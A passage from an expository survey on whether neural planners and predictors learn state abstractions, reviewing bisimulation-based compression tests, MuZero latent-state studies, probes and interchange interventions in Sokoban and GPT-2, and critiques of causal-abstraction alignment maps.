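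The scores for the two models trained on shortest routes may understate how well they represent the map. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears in their training data, so a good predictor should give it a low probability, and the test then counts the turn as rejected. Random walks avoid this problem because they include every legal turn. The model trained on them separated almost every pair of different states but failed to merge half of the pairs of histories that led to the same state. Exact self-prediction allows the same asymmetry. Probing the network's latent states also reveals little about merging. The probe could read the intersection almost perfectly, but the network's predictions still depended on how the taxi had got there.

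To test whether this matters in practice, the experimenters replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, as a detour would. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes, and from 96% to 52% for the one trained with traffic. At 10%, the shares were 8% and 3%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% of the time with three quarters replaced. Its ability to tell states apart evidently mattered more here than its failure to merge them.

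The failure to merge equivalent states still distorted the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. To draw it, the experimenters had to add streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate as the model's. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

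Training data made a similar difference in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A model trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, while one trained on synthetic games did well at both compression and distinction. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The highest compression score among the eight was 0.53. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these scores describe only that generation.

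### Grouping by the next legal move

If a network doesn't group histories by the true state, it may group them in another way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested one possibility, that networks group states by which tokens are legal next. The paper examined inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule a network tends to learn from a few examples.

The experimenters gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a pretrained network on 100 labelled sequences. They recorded its predictions for new sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalizes by state should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same state. Over many sets of labels, it should often predict different labels for sequences that lead to different states. The paper reports a score for each of these two behaviours, scaled so that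 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

In the simplest task, an agent moves left, moves right, or stays put on a line of five positions. An LSTM recurrent network scored 0.78 for treating equivalent states alike and 0.92 for separating different ones, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures, although over 99% of its top predictions were legal moves.

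To test the hypothesis about legal moves, Vafa and colleagues grouped pairs of different states by whether both states had the same legal moves. In Othello, the transformer's score for separating states was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five network types showed a statistically significant gap in the same direction on both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board instead, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

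This grouping corresponds to the first round of partition refinement, with legal moves in place of rewards. On the line of five positions, the agent can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5, but all three moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so the first round puts those three in one group and positions 1 and 5 in groups of their own. The second round separates position 2 from position 3, because "left" from position 2 leads to the end of the line, and separates position 4 in the same way. The networks' tendency to treat positions 2, 3 and 4 alike suggests that they had learned the first split better than the second. They didn't treat these positions as identical, since their scores for such pairs were well above 0.

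These results describe how the networks behaved after fine-tuning had changed their weights, so they are indirect evidence about what the original latent states distinguished. The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for treating equal states alike and 0.36 for separating different ones. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Pretraining also gave the network usable information about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

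In the paper's best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict planets' orbits almost perfectly, but when the experimenters fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions followed no sensible law. Bisimulation partly explains this failure. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, and under gravity a light planet follows practically the same orbit as a heavier one with the same starting position and velocity. A network trained only on positions therefore gains almost nothing from representing a planet's mass, though the force is proportional to it. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test of force magnitudes, the experimenters included two true forces from each solar system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out, and the network still failed. It also failed when they trained it on pairs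 of bodies with similar masses.

The latent states of some small transformers provide evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules can calculate a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two histories with the same belief state give every possible future the same probability, so an ideal predictor would treat them as equivalent.

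A linear map from the network's internal activations recovered these belief states, including the fractal pattern they form for one of the processes. In another process, several belief states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. The transformer also represented these states separately, although the experimenters had to combine activations from several layers to see this. Training on the next token had therefore produced distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, later traced how attention, which combines information from earlier tokens in parallel, produces an approximate version of the belief update.

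A map from activations to belief states tests whether the network distinguishes histories with different belief states, but not whether it merges those that share one. The map would work equally well if the network gave different activations to two histories with the same belief state, as long as the map could ignore the difference. A good fit also doesn't establish that later computation uses the belief state, because the map is a probe.

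### Two agents that simulate each other

One can test compression in latent states by also fitting a map in the opposite direction. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents*. They trained recurrent networks on many versions of a task, so that the networks learned to adapt to a new version while performing it. Some tasks involved predicting the next outcome of a random process with unknown odds, and others involved choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. These tasks have a known Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of what it has seen.

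For a coin with unknown bias, the optimal agent only needs to count heads and tails, so "heads, heads, tails" and "tails, heads, heads" put the agent in the same internal state. If a function maps the trained network's latent state to these counts, the network has kept the necessary distinctions. If another function maps the counts to the network's latent state, the network merges histories with the same counts, because a function gives only one output for each input.

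Mikulik and colleagues trained one small network to translate a trained agent's states into those of an optimal agent, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They checked whether the translated states, and the outputs they led to, matched those of the other agent, and found that each agent could approximately simulate the other. This is the most direct evidence that training can lead an agent to merge and distinguish the same states as a known optimal solution, but it comes from small recurrent networks on tasks whose solutions have short descriptions.

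A researcher could apply the same method to a planner by comparing its latent states with bisimulation classes instead of with the optimal agent. Fitting a function from latent states to classes would test whether the planner distinguishes inequivalent states, and fitting one from classes to latent states would test whether it merges equivalent ones.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero is more fully a planner than a network that predicts the next turn, because it searches through the consequences of possible actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether its model is value equivalent to the environment. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the sum of the discounted rewards the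 model predicted with the true sum.

The model was very accurate over one or two steps, but its errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had collected its training data. They also grew as the action sequence became less likely under that policy. The experimenters then used models saved during training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models poorly evaluated the agent's later, better policies.

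These errors limited planning. A learned policy normally guides MuZero's search toward promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model, search failed completely for the spacecraft and for Breakout. It partly worked for the pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model. The policy's guidance helped partly because it kept the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model was more accurate.

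MuZero's model therefore seems to be roughly value equivalent only for policies that resemble MuZero's recent behaviour. Full bisimulation, which covers every action, would overestimate what such a model represents. But He and colleagues measured predicted rewards and task performance, not latent states. A wrong reward prediction could mean that the encoder merged two states it should have kept apart, or that the dynamics model predicted the wrong next state from a good latent state.

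In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the latent states of small MuZero agents trained on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state consists of position and velocity, and the latent state had four or eight numbers. When they encoded a grid of true states and plotted the results in three dimensions, the grid was still recognizable, though stretched and curved. The encoder had moved some neighbouring points far apart because they have very different values, as the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other.

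In principle, this arrangement could distinguish between two hypotheses, since states can be close in value but far apart under the bisimulation metric, as the start and the door are for a robot with a key. MountainCar is a poor environment for testing this because it has one starting region and one goal, and, as de Vries and colleagues point out, states a few steps apart also have similar values.

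Their more important finding is that MuZero can represent the same situation with two different latent states. It can reach a latent state by encoding an observation or by predicting forward from an earlier latent state. In the plots, the two methods produced diverging sequences of latent states for the same path of the car, and the predicted states occupied a different region from the encoded ones. MuZero's training loss doesn't penalize this divergence, because it compares only predicted rewards, values and policies. The same weakness appears in the proof for linear systems with quadratic costs.

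Judged by latent distance, MuZero fails this compression test. But de Vries and colleagues also tested the agents' behaviour by "blindfolding" them, showing them the true state only at intervals so that they had to rely on their predictions in between. All the agents still solved the task when they saw one state in ten. The rest of the network could evidently use the predicted latent states, even though they were far from the encoded ones. An interpreter who wants to know whether two latent states are equivalent for a planner should therefore compare the predictions and choices they lead to, rather than rely on the distance between them.

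Adding a loss that pulls predicted latent states towards the encoded ones made the sequences agree more closely. With this loss, the agents learned MountainCar faster, and one version solved it with a single observation every 200 steps. The loss did not help with the pole-balancing task. The blindfold results come from one training run per version.

### Redrawing the board

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder to redraw the board or screen from the latent state. They then predicted future latent states, decoded them and compared the resulting pictures with the true ones.

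In the board games, decoded pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects, and deteriorated noticeably beyond the five steps MuZero was trained to predict. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The boards' simplicity could explain the difference, as Guei and colleagues suggest.

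This experiment tests whether the scene can be redrawn from the latent state, which is a much finer standard than bisimulation. The decoder's loss also changes what the network learns. For Atari, the experimenters gave that loss a weight of 25 and added another loss to keep predicted and encoded latent states close to each other. So the results can't show which details an ordinary MuZero would have dropped.

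The latent state can also contain an object that is missing from the decoded image. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to draw the ball even without any prediction steps, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error.

MuZero's results in Gomoku give some evidence of merging. Its search can continue past the end of a game. Nothing after a win can affect the result, so all continuations of a finished game are equivalent, like the ended state in the corridor. In one example, Black had already won when the search added a move that gave White five in a row, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end, although the decoded boards for those positions were blurry. This evidence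 comes from the value output, so the latent states may still have differed in ways that didn't affect it.

### Forcing an agent to merge histories

An agent built on a language model usually keeps its entire history of observations and actions in its input. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that history the agent needs in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They replaced the history with a summary produced by a short computer program. At each step, the program computes a new summary from the previous summary, the latest observation and the last action. The agent therefore can't distinguish between two histories that have the same summary.

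A language model wrote and revised the programs in an evolutionary search. The search favoured short summaries and required the agent to keep at least 90% of its success rate. This standard for equivalence is looser than any in the hierarchy of Li, Walsh and Littman, because the agent may take different actions with the summary than with the full history, as long as it completes about as many tasks.

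The tests covered ten kinds of task in two text-based worlds, one with household chores and one with science experiments. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, success averaged 81.9% with the summaries and 80.2% with the full history, over three runs of 254 new tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The summaries shortened the agent's average input by up to 71% for household tasks and 57% for science tasks. Keeping only the most recent steps, in about the same amount of text, gave a success rate 10 points lower than the summaries. But for two kinds of task, the search found nothing better than a record of the last 40 steps.

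Chittepu and colleagues then hid one type of information at a time from the agent, while the program still tracked all of it.

| Hidden information | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
| Objects the agent is carrying | −8.5 |
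| Current location | −5.2 |
| Target or goal | +0.5 |

Each figure covers only the tasks whose summaries included that information. In one kind of task, the agent had to clean an object and put it somewhere. The summary recorded which objects were already clean, and hiding this reduced success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent never mentioned these records in its written reasoning, so an agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to which distinctions it uses.

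Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the agent's instructions already stated it. The same could happen with any fact that appears in two places, so hiding one type of information at a time can make a necessary distinction look unnecessary.

The experiment shows which histories the summaries can merge without clearly reducing this agent's success. It doesn't test whether the language model's own latent states merge those histories when it receives them in full. The summaries also fit one agent's needs, and a different agent might need other facts. In the household tasks, though, the same programs worked about as well with another model, Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success was 1.5 points lower than with the full history, a difference that could again be due to chance.

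### What people leave out of a plan

People appear to make comparable simplifications on their own. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked people to navigate mazes with several obstacles. They proposed that people plan using only some of the obstacles, which they choose by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of representing each one. On this account, it is worth representing an obstacle that blocks a tempting route, but usually not one in a distant corner.

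After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent, and memory tests gave similar results. The ratings and memory tests are behavioural evidence, but they concern what people represented as well as which route they took.

Under this theory, two mazes that differ only in an obstacle far from any sensible route are equivalent for the planner. But they are not bisimilar, because someone who wandered near the obstacle would reach the goal later in one maze than in the other. People seem to represent mainly what could affect the routes they might take, much as MuZero's model is most accurate for the actions it is likely to choose.

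## Swapping latents, and the step from classes to concepts

In the maze experiments, Ho and colleagues had to ask people which obstacles they had noticed. A researcher studying a network can instead copy part of its latent state from one situation into another and see which predictions change.

### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of such experiments. It treats a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. The network's variables are its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The researcher states a hypothesis as a second, much smaller causal model, an algorithm with variables such as "key" and "position". An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables a part of the network and a function that reads the variable's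 value from that part. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention sets part of a network to a value recorded from a real input, because an arbitrary value might be one that no input produces. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the part's value, then runs it on a base input, replaces the part's value with the recorded one, and lets the computation continue. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the outputs agree.

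Suppose the hypothesis is that a corridor planner computes value from two variables, key and position. The base input shows a robot at the door without a key, which has value 0, and the source input shows a robot at the start with a key, which has value 0.9. If only the key variable is copied from the source into the base, the algorithm outputs 1, which differs from both inputs' values. If swapping the chosen part of the network's latent also raises its prediction to about 1, the pair counts as a match. If that part held the position as well as the key, the prediction would be 0.9, and if it held neither, the prediction would stay at 0.

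Networks often spread one feature over many neurons, so researchers also swap along directions in the latent space. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this distributed version, which amounts to

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying the difference by R Rᵀ keeps only the part that lies along those vectors, so the rest of the base latent state is unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds R by gradient descent, to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

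### Predictions for a swap

An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis about which outputs will change, and bisimulation could supply one. The proposal below has been worked out for the corridor but not for a trained network.

Swapping the whole latent state between two bisimilar states should not change any predicted reward or value, whatever actions the planner considers. If the states are not bisimilar, the swap should change at least one of those predictions. To swap only part of the latent state, the researcher also needs variables, which in the table are key and position.

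| Base | Source | Part swapped | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with key, blue wall | Start with key, white wall | Everything | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start without key | Door without key | Everything | 0 | 0 |
| Start without key | Door with key | Everything | 0 | 1 |
| Start without key | Door with key | Position | 0 | 0 |
| Start without key | Door with key | Key | 0 | 0.9 |
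| Start with key | Door with key | Position | 0.9 | 1 |

A probe might read a robot's position perfectly even when the robot has no key, but swapping that position should have an effect only when the robot has one.

Since "forward" is always the best action, any part of the network would pass a test that compared only actions, even a part unrelated to the task. The researcher has to check the predicted values or rewards instead, and sometimes values are not enough. For example, replacing the latent for the start, with the key in hand, with the latent for the hatch from the extended corridor leaves the value at 0.9 but should change the predicted reward for "forward" from 0 to 0.9. A planner whose reward prediction did not change would be following one of the coarser, value-based criteria.

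The researcher should also report within-class and between-class swaps separately. If the base and source are drawn at random from the nine states, 33 of the 81 pairs fall within one class. A part with no influence on the output would therefore match 41% of the predictions for whole-latent swaps.

In many planners, every computation after the encoder uses only the latent state. Swapping the whole latent state therefore reproduces the outputs for the source input, and the compression and distinction tests give the same information without any intervention. A whole swap is more informative in a planner that combines its memory with each new picture. Suppose the robot carries its key in a closed compartment. The researcher could copy the memory of a robot that had seen its key in a blue corridor into a robot that has no key and is in a white corridor, then show the second robot the white door.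 Bisimulation predicts a value of 1, although the planner never formed that memory in a white corridor.

Swapping only part of the latent state between bisimilar states can show that a planner relies on a difference between them, even if it gives them the same value. For example, a latent state might have one number for wall colour and another, the "odd" number, that is 1 if exactly one of "has a key" and "blue wall" is true. The value predictor compares the two numbers to determine whether the robot has a key. If the robot has a key at both the blue and white doors, swapping the whole latent state between them doesn't change the predicted value. Swapping only the odd number makes the planner predict 0 even though the robot has a key, because the predictor combines that number with the wall colour.

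The researcher can run this test without naming the part, and can try many parts, including random directions. If the encoder has dropped the colour, the two latent states are identical, so no partial swap can have any effect.

However, a partial swap can create a latent state that no input would produce. In the earlier training data, key and wall colour always went together. Copying the colour from a robot with a key to one without uses only familiar pictures, but the resulting latent state may be as unfamiliar to the later layers as a green wall would be to the encoder. The researcher also has to find separate directions for key and colour, which is impossible using data in which they always change together, so pictures of white corridors with a key would still be necessary.

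### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more thorough demonstrations that an agent uses what a probe can decode. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network with no explicit model of the game. It performs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. Each layer's internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square.

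They proposed that the agent plans with two concepts, defined for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers at each square. Most squares are "never", so they report F1 scores. For "up", for example, the F1 score combines the proportion of a probe's "up" labels that are correct with the proportion of true "up" squares it finds. A perfect score is 1. In the last layer, the scores for the four directions were 0.80 to 0.84 for the agent's approach and 0.81 to 0.88 for box pushes. Scores for box pushes were higher in the second layer, at 0.91 to 0.93. Probes given only the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three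 of the directions and at most 0.31 for the other. Adding the surrounding squares raised their scores to between 0.33 and 0.42.

To test whether the agent uses these concepts, the experimenters built 200 levels in which it can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short way. The experimenters added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long way. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

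| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the path levels. The rates varied widely between sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of over 30 points in the path levels. The probe vectors were still much more effective, especially in the last layer.

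These interventions use vectors from a probe rather than the agent's activations on another board, so they are not interchange interventions. Bush and colleagues also chose the concepts themselves. They picked concepts tied to single squares because the future of a Sokoban square depends on its neighbours, and they did not base the choice on any equivalence between boards.

Bisimulation could not have produced these concepts, because they describe what the agent is going to do as well as the state it is in. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the 15 extra ticks improved the probes' predictions of its later moves and let it solve some levels it otherwise failed. The board did not change during those ticks, so bisimulation puts them all in one class. But the agent's internal state differed between the first tick and the last in ways that plausibly affected its play.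 The prediction that swaps within a class change nothing should therefore be limited to latent states from the same stage of the computation.

Within that limit, bisimulation suggests tests for this agent that don't involve plans. If an empty square has walls on every side, filling it in doesn't change any reward, so the original and filled-in boards are bisimilar. Swapping the agent's internal state at that square between the two boards should leave its moves unchanged.

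### Classes are not variables

The corridor's three classes are the door with a key, the start with a key, and every state that never leads to a reward. A person would describe the corridor with two yes-or-no variables, "has a key" and "at the door", which have four combinations. The third class includes states at both the start and the door, so knowing that a state is in this class doesn't tell us the value of "at the door". Knowing the class is therefore enough to predict what follows a swap of the whole latent state, but not a swap of "at the door" alone.

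Several sets of variables fit the same three classes:

| Class | Key, with position only if it matters | "Forward" pays 1 now | "Forward" leads to where it pays 1 | One number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door with key | Yes, door | Yes | No | 1 |
| Start with key | Yes, start | No | Yes | −0.9 |
| No reward to come | No, or ended | No | No | 0 |

The middle two columns are the formulas that separated the classes earlier, and the last column is the line on which a perfectly trained metric encoder could place them. These descriptions give the same result when the whole description is swapped, but different results when only part of it is. Suppose the base is the start with a key and the source is the door with a key. Swapping position gives a robot at the door, worth 1. Swapping the answer to "does 'forward' give a reward of 1 now?" makes both answers yes, which describes no state in the corridor.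 The natural reading is a reward now and another one step later, worth 1.9.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger offer a way to represent a variable that matters only sometimes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested hypotheses about what each layer holds. They could find separate parts for the three numbers up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "this part holds the sum of the first two numbers" were accurate for some swaps and not others.

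They therefore built combined models, which activate different variables for different inputs, and none for some inputs. A combined model for the corridor could activate "position" only when the robot has a key. The more inputs a model covers with internal structure, the stronger the hypothesis, but the harder it is to keep accurate. In both tasks they tried, arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models gave stronger hypotheses than simple models at every level of accuracy.

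One hypothesis, that some 256-dimensional part of the network determines the total of the three numbers, was perfectly accurate at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because the total is the output, and any part large enough to carry all the relevant information will therefore pass. The hypothesis that a given part of the latent state holds the bisimulation class is of the same kind. It can fail if the network has lost a distinction, but if it passes, we learn little about how the network is organised.

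Networks with identical outputs can be organised quite differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each procedure into 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate, and measured the similarity of two networks by how well a linear map could convert one's internal states into the other's. They then computed a congruence score between 0 and 1, which is high when these similarities don't distinguish two groups of networks. Networks built on the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

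All 600 networks divide lists into the same two groups, rearrangements and non-rearrangements, so researchers could not have used that partition to tell whether a network sorts or counts. A similar comparison might help with planners. A researcher could build one set of corridor networks that store key and position and another set that store only the three classes, then measure which set a trained planner more closely resembles.

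### When the alignment map does the work

Alignments are the product of a search, and a flexible enough search can find almost anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for alignment maps that can apply any invertible function to a layer before the swap and undo it afterwards. They show that any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

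- The possible inputs are countable, as strings and digital pictures are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and spare neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input produces different activations in each layer, the map can identify the input from the activations. It can then compute the algorithm's variable, store it in one coordinate and keep everything else in the others. After a swap, the inverse map converts the coordinates back into activations. The map can be chosen so that these activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, in which case the map does all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

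Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They trained invertible neural networks as the maps. One task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the smaller ones never learned the task. With a flexible map, even models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

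The result resembles an older dispute about what it means for a physical system to compute. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised triviality arguments against theories that put few constraints on how a system's states map to a computation's. Their arguments assumed computations whose states have no internal parts. David Chalmers responded by requiring states with components, each of which the physical system must realise separately. Bisimulation classes are states without parts, so on this view they are the weaker kind of description.

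#### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were equally accurate throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. And some networks store features nonlinearly, so a linear map could miss them.

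*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps may also link causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesized variable that isn't there. Suppose, for example, that a latent state has a number c for wall colour, which doesn't affect the predicted value, and a number d, which does affect it but is 0 for every real input. The base has c = 0 and the source has c = 1. Swapping c alone doesn't change the predicted value. But swapping along the diagonal between c and d moves the base's latent state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The change in d changes the predicted value, so the planner appears to use colour. Checking whether a swap produces activations outside their usual range would catch this case.

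More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's examples, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Parasite Features* still recommends trying more flexible maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, because the feature may be present in nonlinear form.

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible maps did poorly on the new names. A map that had found something the network computes should have worked on those too. A researcher could easily run a similar test in the corridor by fitting a map on blue corridors and testing it on white ones.

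#### What merging rules out

The assumption that no two inputs share the same activations matters most for bisimulation, because an encoder that gives bisimilar states identical activations violates it. For example, a correct but needlessly indirect algorithm could first check whether exactly one of "has a key" and "blue wall" is true, then use the wall colour to recover whether the robot has a key. If the latent state keeps the wall colour, a flexible map can align this algorithm with a planner that simply stores whether the robot has a key.

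If the encoder has dropped the colour, the alignment fails. Suppose the base is a robot with a key at a blue door and the source is one at a white door. Replacing the odd number makes the algorithm treat the robot as having no key, so its output falls from 1 to 0. But the two latent states are identical, so no swap between them can change the network's output, whatever map the researcher uses. Swaps between bisimilar states can therefore refute algorithms that depend on distinctions the encoder has dropped.

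This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each of the three classes still has its own latent state, so the theorem can apply again to algorithms that take the class as input. Trained networks also rarely merge states exactly, and a flexible map could use very small differences between them. Adding a little noise to the latent states before applying the map would make that harder.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter definition of causal abstraction that might also help. The ordinary definition requires that querying the network and translating the answer gives the same result as translating the query first and running it on the algorithm. Bisimulation has the same form, with a time step in place of the query. The stricter definition also requires each mechanism in the algorithm to correspond to its own part of the network. They leave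 open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this condition.

### Finding names for the classes

The simplest way to name a class is by a feature that all its states share and no other state has. This works for two of the corridor's classes, but the third has no such visible feature. An interpreter who expected a class for "no key" would misname it, and might be puzzled when a robot that has just opened the door has the same latent state as one that never had a key. Larger problems, such as the taxi routes in Manhattan with their roughly 21 million states, have too many classes to name individually.

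Separating formulas scale better, because one formula can divide many classes at once. In principle, 25 yes-or-no formulas could distinguish 21 million classes, since 2²⁵ is about 34 million, but the worst case requires one fewer formula than there are classes. The formulas also behave like variables, so a researcher could look for a direction corresponding to each and swap along it. But a difference that emerges after 30 moves may need a formula 30 steps deep. A short formula such as "going forward twice gives a reward of 1" is readable, but one that long for a Go position probably would not be.

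A preference for simple maps can help choose between sets of variables. In the corridor, a researcher could fit linear maps for key and position, for the two formulas, and for the single number, then compare their accuracy on held-out states. If key and position did much better than the other two, that would be some evidence that the planner is organised around them. The researcher would also need to fit the same maps to an untrained network as a control. The comparison ranks only the candidates the researcher included.

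In practice, bisimulation may be more useful for checking proposed concepts than for generating them. Suppose a person proposes "wall colour", "position" and "key". The task never requires the colour, and it requires the position only when the robot has a key. Having a key separates the reward-bearing classes from the third class, although it has no clear meaning once the episode has ended. These conclusions follow from the partition, without anyone judging whether wall colour looks important, and each one predicts the result of a swap.
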